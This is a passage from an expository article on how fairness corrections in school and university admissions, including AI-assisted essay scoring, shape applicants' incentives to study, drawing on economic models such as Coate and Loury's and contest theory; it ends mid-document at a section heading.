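# Fairness corrections in algorithmic admissions when applicants respond to incentives

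## Admissions rules as incentives, and the meanings of fairness

An admissions rule is the procedure a school or university with more applicants than seats uses to choose among them. Many institutions make corrections to their rules, which are changes meant to make the results fairer to a disadvantaged group. They reserve seats, add points to some scores, guarantee places to the top students of every high school, or make a test optional. Applicants respond to these corrections. They may study more or less, apply elsewhere, switch schools or withhold a bad score, so a correction that looked fair when its designers tested it on last year's applicants can work differently on next year's. Economists and computer scientists have both written about this feedback, and much of their disagreement is about what a rule encourages students to do and what "fair" means once they have done it.

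### From a cut-off to a statistical model

An admissions algorithm is any rule definite enough that two clerks applying it to the same files would produce the same list, with or without a computer. New York City's specialized high schools have one of the simplest. According to NYC Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools*, the schools that use the entrance exam make offers in descending order of score. Nobody sets a pass mark in advance, so the cut-off is the score of the last student to get an offer. Chalkbeat's *Fewer Black and Latino students win offers to attend specialized high schools* (2025) reported that nearly 26,000 eighth graders took the exam in the 2025 round and 4,000 got an offer. Stuyvesant, the most selective of the schools, made 781 offers, 8 of them to Black students. Figures like that are why people propose corrections.

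Some schools admit students by a points formula. Chicago Public Schools fills its selective high schools by total points, half from final seventh-grade grades and half from the district's admissions test. It also publishes the lowest total admitted to each program the year before, so families know the formula and roughly how many points their child will need.

The rule at the far end is a statistical model, a program fitted to past files and the scores people gave them, which then scores new files. Applicants cannot see its formula but can guess what it rewards. Universities now use such models mostly for parts of a file. Virginia Tech is the best documented case. Two people used to score each application essay there. Since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one AI model have scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person steps in when the two scores differ by more than two points.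 Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model as a check on the human score and reserve every final decision for staff. By that description, the model mainly affects which essays get a second human reader. The university adopted it to handle the volume of applications. It received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2 percent more than the year before, for a class of about 7,000. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout*, reported that the tool can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a human reader averages two minutes per essay.

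The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill started earlier. Its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, obtained the contract, and the paper's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) dates the practice to 2019. A commercial engine, trained on scores from the university's strongest evaluators, grades the writing quality of essays from one to four. Readers can override the grade, and the vice provost for enrollment doubted that it would ever decide an application by itself. But the university told The Daily Tar Heel (2025) that the grade is one of several scores used in admissions decisions, so it is part of the admissions rule.

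Other universities differ in whether and how they use AI. Gecker also reported that Caltech has an AI chatbot interview applicants on video about the research projects they submit, and that faculty review the recordings. ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges in the application* reports that North Carolina State uses AI to summarize key data from the application and transcript before a person reads the file. The University of Washington Graduate School's *AI Usage in Graduate Admissions* (2026) forbids programs to let AI directly rank, select or eliminate candidates. Robin, an assistant director in the University of Southern California's admissions office, writes in the post *Humanizing the Admission Process* that the university uses neither AI nor a formula in its review.

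Nobody seems to know how common all this is. In a letter of September 7, 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to find out. The committee mentions reports that some schools use AI tools for final decisions, or are considering it, though no institution named above acknowledges doing so.

### Why a rule is also an incentive

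Whatever form the rule takes, it tells a student what raises the chance of a seat. Suppose a student has a chance *p*₀ of admission without extra study and *p*₁ with it. Let *V* be the stakes, meaning the difference in payoff between being admitted and being rejected, and let *c* be the cost of the study in time, money or strain. Study is worth it when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *c*

For example, a student might value a seat at $40,000, and a year of extra study might raise the chance of admission from 20 to 35 percent at a cost equivalent to $5,000. The expected gain is 0.15 × $40,000, or $6,000, which is more than the cost, so the student studies.

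The inequality depends on the difference between the two chances of admission, which a correction can raise, lower or leave unchanged. Suppose the student now gets bonus points. If the chances become 40 percent without study and 55 percent with it, the student is much better off but has the same reason to study as before. If they become 40 and 50 percent, studying is worth only $4,000 and the student stops. If they become 25 and 45 percent, studying is worth $8,000. A bonus can have any of these effects, depending on where the student stood to begin with and how the other applicants' scores are spread.

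The same arithmetic explains why students with very low or very high chances of admission may study less. If a year of study would raise a student's chance from 1 to 2 percent, or from 97 to 98 percent, the expected gain is $400. Researchers use the term "discouragement effect" for the drop in effort among students who think they can't get a seat.

### Contests and equilibrium

The two chances, treated so far as plain numbers, depend on how other applicants do. Admission is a contest, meaning a competition for a fixed number of seats. If each of New York's 26,000 test-takers gained ten points, the cut-off would rise by ten points and the same 4,000 students would get offers. Chicago's published minimum reflects how last year's applicants did, so this year's may be higher if applicants do better.

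In a simple example, two equally well-prepared students compete for one seat, again worth $40,000, and studying costs $5,000. If only one studies, that student gets the seat. If both study, or neither does, the school tosses a coin. Studying therefore raises a student's chance of admission by 50 percentage points whatever the other does. That increase is worth $20,000, so both study. This is an equilibrium because neither student would gain by changing behaviour, given the rule and what the other does. Each has the same even chance as if neither had studied, but is $5,000 poorer. The spending has lasting value if it taught them algebra, but not if it paid for a consultant to polish an essay.

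If the cost of studying rises to $25,000 for one student, perhaps because she works evenings, she won't study, since studying would still bring her only $20,000. The other student then studies and gets the seat every time, even though the two have the same ability and the rule treats them identically.

There can also be more than one equilibrium. The economists Coate and Loury described in 1993 how people who all start out unqualified, and can invest in acquiring a skill, may settle into different habits depending on their group. Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* that a skill gap between groups can result from the equilibrium they reached, without any difference in inherited ability. A model fitted to data from that equilibrium would treat the gap as an inherent difference between the groups.

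### What applicants do, and what corrections look like

Applicants can respond to an admissions rule with *effort* or *gaming*. Effort is demanding work that raises both real preparation and the score, while gaming raises the score or secures eligibility without raising preparation. Much test coaching involves both. Low-income students can game admissions too. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports on a review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, where the language also grew more uniform after AI tools arrived in 2022. Low-income students may use AI more because a chatbot costs much less than a consultant.

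Students also choose where to apply. Applications to Virginia Tech and many other colleges rose steeply after they made the SAT optional, although such a rise could have other causes. When a test is optional, applicants can withhold a weak score. UNC-Chapel Hill limits this by using grade thresholds to determine who must submit a score.

Eligibility rules also create incentives. New York's Discovery program offers disadvantaged students who score just under the cut-off a second way into the specialized high schools. Under NYC Public Schools' *Summer 2025 Discovery Program Information*, public school students must attend a school with an Economic Need Index of at least 60 percent, and other students must live in an area where at least 60 percent of families are below the poverty line. A family whose child attends a public school at 58 percent therefore has a reason to change schools that is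 unrelated to the teaching. Applicants must also show that they are individually disadvantaged, and some families have a reason to exaggerate whenever they supply the evidence themselves.

The corrections that set off these responses come in a handful of types:

- A quota reserves a share of seats for a group, whose members then compete only with each other for them.
- A bonus adds points to the scores of a favoured group, or multiplies them by some factor.
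- A class-rank guarantee admits everyone above a certain rank in their own high school, however strong or weak the school.
- A preference for low income or a poor neighbourhood relies on a proxy, a permitted input correlated with group membership.
- An optional-test policy lets applicants decide whether the school sees a score.
- A lottery draws at random among applicants who clear some minimum.

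Real admissions rules combine these approaches. Chicago Public Schools fills the first 30 percent of selective seats strictly by score and divides the rest equally among tiers based on applicants' addresses. The second step is in effect a quota based on a proxy. American institutions rely on proxies partly because the law now restricts the use of race itself.

### Four definitions of fairness on one table

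Whether a correction makes a rule fairer depends on how one measures fairness. In an example with two groups of 100 applicants each, applicants are qualified if they have the preparation the course requires. The share who are qualified, called the base rate, is 50 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The school cannot observe preparation directly, so it uses a test that, in both groups, passes 80 percent of qualified applicants and fails 80 percent of unqualified ones.

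The school admits all 82 students who pass under a single cut-off. Under equal quotas, it reserves 41 of the 82 seats for each group, so it has to reject nine students from group A who passed and admit nine from group B who failed. It has no other information to choose by, so it draws lots. The table shows a typical draw, in whole numbers of students.

| | Single cut-off, group A | Single cut-off, group B | Equal quotas, group A | Equal quotas, group B |
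|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified students admitted | 40 | 16 | 33 | 17 |
| Unqualified students admitted | 10 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Admission rate | 50% | 32% | 41% | 41% |
| Chance of a seat if qualified | 80% | 80% | 66% | 85% |
| Chance of a seat if unqualified | 20% | 20% | 16% | 30% |
| Qualified share of those admitted | 80% | 50% | 80% | 41% |
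| Does the rule use group membership? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

*Demographic parity* requires equal admission rates across groups. The single cut-off doesn't meet this requirement, since it admits 50 percent of one group and 32 percent of the other, while the quotas meet it by construction.

*Error-rate balance* requires equal admission rates across groups among qualified applicants, and likewise among unqualified ones. The single cut-off meets this condition, since it admits 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified applicants in each group, but the quotas do not. Computer scientists often call the condition "equalized odds". *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), a model of college selection over time, defines a fair rule in the same way, as one with equal selection rates across groups for each type of candidate.

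*Predictive parity* asks that the admitted students of each group contain the same share of qualified ones. Both rules fail. Under the single cut-off, 80 percent of the admitted students from group A are qualified and only 50 percent of those from group B. (The formal version in Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, makes the matching demand of the rejected students, and the cut-off fails there as well: 10 of the 50 rejected in group A are qualified, against 4 of 68 in group B.)

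Unlike the other conditions, *group-blindness* concerns the rule's inputs, so it cannot be checked from the counts of admitted students. The single cut-off is group-blind, but the quotas are not. A group-blind rule can still fail any of the other conditions. If coaching helped unqualified students in group A pass more often than those in group B, the same cut-off would no longer have balanced error rates.

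The best-known public dispute over these definitions concerned COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica complained that low-risk Black defendants were more likely than low-risk white ones to get a high-risk score, which violates error-rate balance. The company behind the program replied that a high-risk score was equally likely to be right for either group, which is predictive parity. Both could be correct, because when base rates differ, no rule meets both conditions except in special cases.

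### Effort, net payoff and three views

The number of qualified students is fixed in the table, but in Patty and Penn's model people choose whether to do the thing the algorithm is meant to detect. They point out that error-rate balance then gives members of both groups the same incentive, a meaning it lacks in the usual statistics. Under the single cut-off, for example, becoming qualified raises a student's chance of admission from 20 to 80 percent in either group. If a seat is worth $40,000, that is a gain of $24,000, and everyone who can become qualified for less will do so. If half of group A and a fifth of group B have costs under $24,000, the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, as in the table. Group B then has fewer qualified students only because preparation costs its members more.

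Under the quotas, becoming qualified raises a student's chance of admission by 50 percentage points in group A and 55 in group B, which is worth $20,000 and $22,000 respectively. The work is no longer worthwhile for students in group A with costs between $20,000 and $24,000, or for students in group B with costs between $22,000 and $24,000. Next year's base rates therefore fall, and the right-hand half of the table has to be recomputed until it stops changing. Quotas don't always reduce the gain from becoming qualified. It drops here because a crude test left the school drawing lots, and a finer score could raise it for one or both groups. But the example shows how a correction that meets its target on last year's applicants can miss it on the next ones.

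Finocchiaro and colleagues criticize machine learning for traditionally treating people as data points without agency. They write that most of its fairness definitions also assume a positive decision is worth the same to everybody. *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (2025) similarly argues that fairness criteria typically constrain a model's outputs after the fact and leave open how an institution should design its decision procedure.

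One meaning of fairness is equal effort for equal reward, which means students in either group should have to give up the same amount for the same chance of a seat. Under the single cut-off, becoming qualified costs $15,000 for a student in group A and $30,000 for an equally able student in group B. Error-rate balance holds perfectly, but the student in group B would still have to pay twice as much for the same 80 percent chance.

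The other measure is equal net payoff, which subtracts the cost of preparation from the expected value of the seat. The student in group A does best by preparing, since an 80 percent chance at a $40,000 seat is worth $32,000, and subtracting the $15,000 cost leaves $17,000. Preparing would leave the student in group B only $2,000, so she does better to skip it and accept a 20 percent chance, worth $8,000. One measure can be met without the other. A $9,000 grant to the student in group B, paid whether or not she prepares, would equalize the payoffs but leave her cost of preparation unchanged.

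Patty and Penn use a criterion closely related to net payoff called envy-freeness, which holds when nobody about to go through the algorithm would rather belong to the other group. They prove that if people's preferences do not depend on their group, an envy-free rule must satisfy error-rate balance. When costs are unequal, preferences do depend on group, and the student in group B has reason to envy the one in group A even under a rule with equal error rates. Measuring net payoff can also reveal harm that comparisons between groups miss. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite work by Hu and Chen (2020) showing that a parity requirement can leave every group worse off, including the intended beneficiaries.

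People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what corrections do, because they expect different numbers in the inequality. Some hold that corrections weaken the reason to study, because favoured students can win a seat with less work while some of the others stop believing they can win one. Others hold that corrections strengthen it, because they bring a seat within reach of students who had given up on one and make it riskier for the frontrunners to ease off. A third group thinks the main problem is *c*, which measures how hard it is to raise a score. In their view, as long as *c* differs between groups, correcting only the admissions rule will leave disadvantaged students either working harder for the same seat or not trying for it.

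## The view that corrections weaken the reason to study

An admissions bonus can lower the gain from studying, leave it unchanged or raise it. Critics of preferential admissions often say that students who can get in with less preparation will prepare less, and Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, worked out when the critics are right. They wrote about employers who assign workers to a good job or a basic one, and later writers applied their reasoning to education. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021), for instance, warns that fairness corrections to algorithms could backfire in the way Coate and Loury described. Below, a school stands in for the employer and a seat for the good job.

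The argument is hard to dismiss because its assumptions favor the other side. Coate and Loury assume that the two groups have the same abilities and costs, and that the decision-maker dislikes neither. They still find that a correction can leave one group less prepared than before.

### How a belief confirms itself

Each student privately knows how hard it would be to become qualified, and decides whether to do so before applying. The school sees the student's group and a noisy signal, such as a test score between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for qualified students. It gains from admitting a qualified student and loses from admitting an unqualified one, so it sets a standard for each group and admits everyone who meets it. When the school believes a larger share of a group is qualified, it is more willing to trust a middling score from that group, so it sets a lower standard.

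For students, what matters is how much qualifying raises the chance of reaching the standard. That gain is zero if the standard is so low that everyone passes, and zero again if it is so high that nobody does. Suppose a qualified student passes a standard *s* with probability 1 − *s*² and an unqualified one with probability (1 − *s*)². The gain is then

(1 − *s*²) − (1 − *s*)² = 2*s*(1 − *s*)

which is 0.18 at *s* = 0.1, 0.50 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.18 at *s* = 0.9. Lowering a middling standard therefore weakens the incentive to prepare, and lowering a very high one strengthens it.

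If the school loses as much from admitting an unqualified student as it gains from admitting a qualified one, it should admit anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. With this test, its standard for a group should equal one minus the share of that group it believes to be qualified. Suppose a seat is worth $40,000 and, in both groups, 20 percent of students can become qualified for $12,800 or less and 70 percent for $16,800 or less.

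If the school believes that 70 percent of group A is qualified, it sets a standard of 0.3. Qualifying then raises a student's chance of admission by 42 percentage points, which is worth $16,800, so 70 percent of the group qualifies. If the school believes that only 20 percent of group B is qualified, it sets a standard of 0.8. Qualifying then raises the chance by 32 points, which is worth $12,800, so 20 percent qualifies. Both beliefs prove correct, although the groups differ only in what the school expected of them.

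Coate and Loury call the belief about group B a negative stereotype. Even an employer who understood the whole mechanism could not close the gap alone, because workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet. The argument does not require a single test score, since *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) builds a similar model in which an algorithm uses many features of each person. Multiple equilibria also complicate fairness audits. As *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out, a decision-maker's rule in one equilibrium may meet a fairness goal that its rule in another violates.

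### The patronizing equilibrium

Suppose a regulator now requires equal admission rates (demographic parity). In the example, the school has been admitting 78 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. If group B is a small minority, the school loses least by leaving group A's standard roughly where it is and lowering group B's until 78 percent of its applicants pass. But only 20 percent of them are currently qualified, so the standard has to fall to 0.14, less than half of group A's. Qualifying now adds only 24 percentage points to a group B student's chance of admission, so fewer of them bother, and the next year the school has to lower the standard a little further to hit the same rate.

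The process settles down eventually. If the costs of the cheapest 20 percent are spread evenly between zero and $12,800, it ends as follows.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Chance of a seat if qualified | 91% | 36% | 98% |
| Chance of a seat if unqualified | 49% | 4% | 75% |
| Value of the gain from qualifying | $16,800 | $12,800 | $9,300 |
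| Share of the group qualified | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Admission rate | 78% | 10% | 78% |

Coate and Loury call this outcome a patronizing equilibrium. The admission rates match, but group B is less prepared than before and the school's low opinion of it is still correct. Students in group B are no lazier than those in group A, but they have a 75 percent chance of a seat without preparing, so most of them sensibly decide that improving their odds isn't worth the effort. If the regulator dropped the requirement, the school would go back to a high standard for group B, and the group would lose its gains in admission and gradually return to 20 percent qualified.

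The correction does harm here because it lowers group B's standard too far. That standard started above the middle of the scale, and any new one between 0.2 and 0.8 would have given the group's members more reason to prepare than they had before. The harm is also likely to be smaller than in this example. In a simpler case from Coate and Loury, the only test results are "pass", "fail" and "unclear". With values in the range they suggest, the qualified share of group B falls from 49 to 44 percent while group A stays at 56.

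The same requirement also allows a good outcome, in which both groups face a standard of 0.3 and 70 percent of each is qualified. Coate and Loury prove that this is the only possible outcome if raising a group's standard always reduces the share of the group admitted, even after counting the students who respond by preparing. Each admission rate then corresponds to only one standard, so equal rates require equal standards. Equal standards give both groups the same incentive to prepare, and the regulator can withdraw the correction without undoing its effect.

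As a rough guide, they expect this when the test reveals little about who has prepared, or when preparation is so expensive that it would not pay off for the average person even under the standard that rewards it most. The example above does not meet the condition because half of each group has costs between $12,800 and $16,800, so a modest change in the incentive changes whether many students prepare.

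The result also depends on where the stereotype comes from. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), firms have hired too few minority candidates to judge them accurately, so they underestimate them and hire too few again. A temporary preference for minority candidates solves this by giving firms the missing data. In Coate and Loury's model, employers' beliefs are already accurate, so more data wouldn't change them unless workers' behaviour changed first.

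### How well the premises fit admissions

The patronizing result requires group A's standard to be below the peak, which it probably isn't at a very selective school. With the test in the example, any standard below 0.5 admits more than a quarter of even the unqualified applicants, so a school that admits less than a quarter of each group must set both groups' standards above 0.5. New York's specialized high schools make offers to about 15 percent of test-takers. If their exam worked like the one in the example, equalizing admission rates would give group B more reason to study, but it would also raise group A's standard and so give group A less reason to study.

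Coate and Loury themselves make the general point for groups that differ in costs and face no false or self-confirming stereotype from employers. A small preference widens the skill gap if both standards start below the peak and narrows it if both start above. The argument therefore fits a university that admits most of its applicants better than it fits Stuyvesant. But a school's overall admission rate can be misleading, because a strong student with a large bonus may face a very low effective standard even at a school that rejects most applicants.

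The second premise is that seats are not scarce. An employer in the model can promote everyone who seems worth promoting, and the two groups affect each other only once the regulator links their promotion rates. Fang and Moro (2010) remark in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that without such a policy the groups could be living on separate islands. College applicants, however, compete for the same places, and the model in Cotton, Hickman and Price's *Affirmative Action, Shifting Competition, and Human Capital Accumulation* starts from that competition.

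This effect depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose the school in the example can fill only as many seats as it did before the requirement. If group B makes up 5 percent of applicants, both groups end up with an admission rate of 75 percent, and in the first year group B's gain from qualifying still falls from 32 points to 28. If the groups are equally large, both admission rates become 44 percent, with group A's standard rising to 0.65 and group B's falling only to 0.41. The gain from qualifying then rises from 42 points to 46 in group A and from 32 to 48 in group B. The correction therefore gives both groups more reason to study, at least at first, although it did harm when seats were unlimited and group B was a small minority.

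Linking the groups doesn't entirely remove the danger. Fang and Moro describe a version by Moro and Norman in which wages adjust and each group's investment affects the other's incentives. In that version, too, unequal outcomes can persist under a quota, and the quota can even lower the wages of the people it is meant to help.

The third premise is that students know the standard they face. If group B's students had still believed they needed 0.8 after the school lowered the bar to 0.14, they would have prepared as much as before. Similarly, a correction that should encourage students can't do so if they never hear of it. Chicago's families can look up last year's minimum score, but applicants to a university that weighs essays, grades and background together have to guess the standard, perhaps from who got in the year before. Their guesses may be several years out of date.

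### Laboratory tests

Employers' beliefs and workers' private costs are hard to observe, so economists have tested the model in the laboratory. In *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) had volunteers play workers from the disadvantaged group while a computer played the employers. The volunteers chose whether to pay for skills before, during and after a quota. The experiment had three versions with different parameters. The theory predicted that the stereotype would vanish in one, that a patronizing equilibrium with some improvement would arise in another, and that investment would fall in the third. The direction of the changes mostly matched the theory, but the amounts didn't, and volunteers invested substantially more than predicted throughout. These results support the mechanism but suggest that the model exaggerates how readily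 people stop preparing when they no longer benefit from it. Unlike college applicants, however, the volunteers played repeated rounds and saw the result of each.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, let people play the firms as well. They first made investment more expensive for "purple" workers than for "green" ones, then equalized the costs. Firms still hired fewer purple workers, and purple workers still invested less. A subsidy to firms for hiring purple workers almost eliminated the difference and raised purple workers' investment, but firms' beliefs hardly changed. When the subsidy ended, the old pattern returned, although a subsidy that ran twice as long left some improvement.

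The two experiments found different effects of a correction on effort because they reward effort differently. In the game that Dianat and colleagues used, skills benefit only workers who get hired, so the promise of a job gives workers a reason to invest in skills. In Coate and Loury's model, skills benefit workers by helping them get the job, so guaranteeing the job removes that reason. Admission is closer to the first case when an unprepared student would fail the course, and closer to the second when nearly everyone admitted earns a valuable degree.

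### What Coate and Loury proposed instead

The simplest remedy would be a group-blind rule. If both groups faced one standard, they would have the same incentive to prepare and, if preparing were equally hard for both, would do so at the same rate. Coate and Loury don't pursue this remedy because a regulator can't see everything an employer sees, and so can't check that people with equal signals got equal treatment. That objection is weak for a school that ranks applicants by a single exam score. If such a school's groups still differ in preparation, something other than the standard must be the cause. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* finds that stereotypes rooted in social inequality can persist under group-blind admissions, and that eliminating them would perversely require a higher standard for the disadvantaged group.

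Coate and Loury say that subsidizing the investment itself would easily break the stereotype, but they rule it out because nobody can readily monitor how hard a person studies. They instead recommend paying members of the disadvantaged group who win the good job. In the example, a grant of $12,500 to every student in group B who gets in would make a seat worth $52,500. Even at the old standard of 0.8, qualifying would then be worth $16,800, enough for 70 percent of the group to qualify. The school would see better applicants and lower its standard, and the regulator could phase out the grant.

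Paying the school for each student it admits from group B is riskier because a large payment, like a quota, can lead it to lower the standard too far. The grant to students fails in one case, when the school admits nobody from group B, because a reward for winning a seat doesn't motivate someone with no chance of one. Coate and Loury conclude that requiring the school to admit some of the group may then be the only remedy.

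A requirement can also start low and rise over time. Fang and Moro report that Coate and Loury, in a companion paper where employers are also prejudiced, found that gradually rising targets might do more to remove disparities than requiring proportional representation immediately. The example here shows why that could hold even without prejudice. If the regulator had asked the school to admit 35 percent of group B in the first year, instead of 78 percent, the standard would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. Qualifying would then have been worth $20,000, and at least 70 percent of the group would have had reason to prepare.

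## The view that corrections strengthen the reason to study

Coate and Loury's warning applies when a correction lowers the standard too far. Twelve years later, in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, Fryer and Loury (2005) argued against treating it as a general law. They list seven common beliefs about affirmative action that they consider mistaken, including the belief that it undercuts the incentive to invest in skills. They argue that economic theory doesn't settle the question in advance. A preference lets some students relax because they would have got in anyway, but it gives others a reason to start working because they now have a chance of admission. Which kind of student is more common depends on the school and the group.

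That reply only rebuts a confident claim. A bolder view, drawn from models of contests, is that a well-designed correction will usually raise the effort of the group it favours. Seats are scarce in these models, so a student's reason to study depends on who their rivals are.

### How stronger rivals change effort

In the model of Cotton and colleagues, a large number of students compete for seats that vary in desirability. Each student privately knows how burdensome effort is for her and decides how much to prepare. The best-prepared student gets the most desirable seat, the second-best-prepared gets the next most desirable, and so on. Because every student gets a seat, her only decision is how hard to compete.

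A student should go on preparing as long as the next bit of work keeps her ahead of enough rivals to pay for itself. In the simplest version, preparation is worth nothing apart from the seat it wins, and each point of it costs a given student the same amount *c*. Her preparation above the required minimum is then

*h*(*c*) = *V* × ∫ *f*(*u*)/*u* d*u*, taken from *u* = *c* up to the highest cost in the contest

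where *V* is the difference in value between the best seat and the worst, and *f*(*u*) is the density of rivals whose cost is *u*. The integral adds up the rivals with higher costs than hers, because those are the ones she has to stay ahead of. Dividing by *u* gives less weight to rivals with very high costs, who are easy to outdo.

Suppose low costs become more common, so that a student's rivals are stronger. A middling student then has fewer rivals to stay ahead of, so she prepares less. The student with the lowest cost still has to stay ahead of everyone, and they are now harder to beat, so she prepares more. Cotton and colleagues prove that a single cutoff always separates the stronger students, who prepare more, from the rest, who prepare less. The drop in effort among the weaker students is called the discouragement effect.

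A proportional quota reverses this for a disadvantaged group. It sets aside seats at every level of quality in proportion to the group's share of applicants, so that its members compete only with each other. To see the sizes involved, take two equally large groups and suppose that the best seat is worth $40,000 more than the worst. A point of preparation costs between $400 and $800. Low costs are common in group A and become steadily rarer toward $800, while group B is the mirror image. The formula gives these amounts of preparation, in points above the minimum:

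| Student's cost per point | Single contest, either group | Quota, group A | Quota, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 69 | 77 | 61 |
| $500 | 47 | 38 | 56 |
| $600 | 29 | 15 | 42 |
| $700 | 13 | 3 | 23 |

Under the quota, average preparation rises from 19 points to 28 in group B and falls from 42 to 35 in group A. The overall average rises slightly, from 30.7 points to 31.5. Only students with costs below roughly $436 go against their group's trend. In group B, where they make up less than 1 percent of students, they prepare less because they no longer face their toughest competitors. In group A, where they make up about 17 percent, they prepare more. Students in the middle of the cost range gain most in group B. A student with a cost of $800 has no reason to go beyond the minimum under either rule.

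To check that the pattern doesn't depend on such convenient assumptions, Cotton and colleagues computed about 1.7 million equilibria, varying the size of the groups, the spread of costs, how steeply costs rise and how much preparation is worth for its own sake. The same dividing line appeared every time. In the results they show, the quota raised average preparation in the disadvantaged group and in the whole population, while the advantaged group's average could move either way. They conclude that the quota makes most of the disadvantaged group work harder. *Affirmative action and human capital investment* (Cotton, Hickman and Price, 2022) later supported this conclusion with a field experiment on schoolchildren.

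The weakest part of the conclusion is that most of the disadvantaged group would work more. The theorem locates the dividing line between students who would and those who would not, but how many fall on each side depends on how costs are spread within the group. The conclusion also weakens if getting a middling seat instead of a poor one matters much more than getting the best seat instead of a middling one. Cotton and colleagues tried 1,152 combinations of these conditions, and in only 40 percent of them could they guarantee that at least half of the disadvantaged group would work more. The figure rises to 87 percent when they exclude cases where the groups barely differ or where most of the value lies in escaping the bottom. They regard those cases as uninteresting, but the second kind fairly describes a country where any degree pays well and the university's name matters little. Because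 the guarantee is cautious, the result may well hold in some cases that don't meet it.

According to Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, standard lottery-style contests assume that a leader's effort makes the trailing player's effort less effective. They build a two-player contest in which the leader's effort can instead make the trailing player's more effective, and find that several familiar conclusions of contest theory depend on the usual assumption. That assumption may fail for classmates who study together, since a strong student's notes help the weaker one.

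Strong competitors also may not ease off when their rivals are weak. The standard two-player model predicts that both players try less as the gap between them widens, the weaker one because winning is unlikely and the stronger one because she expects her opponent to try less. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) finds that stronger players in professional darts did not follow this prediction, possibly because they failed to foresee that their opponents would try less. If strong students in a favoured group are also slow to notice that their competition has weakened, a quota will reduce their effort less than the table suggests.

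### When a whole group gives up

Cotton and colleagues' model has a seat for every applicant, so nobody drops out of the contest. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) studies a harsher contest, in which all seats are alike and the school admits only a fraction α of applicants. An admitted student receives a reward *S*, the stakes of the contest, and everyone else receives nothing.

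Each student chooses an effort *m*, which costs *Cm*²/2, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The coefficient *C* is the same for everyone in a group but can differ between groups, for example because one group can't easily afford preparatory courses. A student's quality equals her effort on average, with some luck either way. The school gets a noisy estimate of that quality, and the noise can be greater for a group it knows less well. It combines the estimate with what it knows about the student's effort and admits the applicants with the highest expected quality. If the cut-off is *t*, a student's expected payoff is

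*S* × Φ((*m* − *t*)/σ) − *Cm*²/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the student's distance from the cut-off into a chance of admission. The spread σ measures how much the school's judgments differ among students who made the same effort.

When the reward is large, students are willing to make efforts so great that luck hardly matters by comparison. Someone who works a little beyond the cut-off is almost sure to get in, and someone who stays well below it is almost sure not to. No student will spend more on the contest than the seat is worth, so the most she will do is the effort at which *Cm*²/2 = *S*, which is

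*m* = √(2*S*/*C*)

As long as the cut-off is below this point, students work about as hard as it requires, so raising it makes them work harder. Once the cut-off passes this point, they give up and do almost no work, which is the most abrupt form of the discouragement effect.

Suppose the reward is 800, the high-cost group H has a coefficient of 4 and the low-cost group L has a coefficient of 1. Students in H give up when the cut-off passes √(1,600/4), or 20, and students in L give up when it passes √1,600, or 40.

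In equilibrium, the cut-off settles at one of these two points. If L has enough students to fill every seat, it settles at 40. Below 40, all of them would find the cut-off worth clearing, which is more than the school can admit, and above 40 none of them would. At 40 they are indifferent, so just enough of them work to fill the seats and the rest do almost nothing. Students in H also do almost nothing, because 40 is far beyond their breaking point. If L is too small to fill the seats, the cut-off settles at 20. Everyone in L then clears it, and just enough students in H clear it to fill the remaining seats.

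Noise in the school's estimates plays no part in this, although a whole literature treats it as the main cause of unequal admissions. Each group's breaking point grows with the square root of the reward, and so does the distance between the two. In the example they are 20 units apart, and they would be 40 apart if the reward quadrupled. Noise also shifts each breaking point, but the shift becomes negligible beside that distance as the reward grows. Noise decides the outcome only when the groups have equal costs and differ in no other way. Then the group that the school finds harder to assess works more and wins more than its share of seats, because a school that distrusts a group's scores gives more weight to its members' efforts, which makes effort less risky for them.

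The result changes when rewards are small. If a seat is worth less than about eight times the cost of the effort needed to raise one's quality from zero by one σ, there is no breaking point, and students adjust their effort smoothly as the cut-off moves. Luck still decides a good deal, so noise matters as well as cost. When seats are few enough, the group that is harder to assess is underrepresented, just as it would be if students didn't respond to the rule. This is because the school's best guesses about that group's members bunch together, so few of them stand out. Emelianov and colleagues find that such a group can even work harder than the other and still have a lower admission rate.

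Real contests fall somewhere between these extremes. In the simulations, with the low-cost coefficient and the larger spread both set to 1, the large-reward results are already a good approximation when the reward is 100. The breaking point for that group is then about 14, or 14 times the spread due to luck. That might describe a heavily drilled entrance exam. It seems less plausible for a university that weighs essays and recommendations, because no amount of work can make a student that sure of the decision.

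### What equal admission rates do to effort and quality

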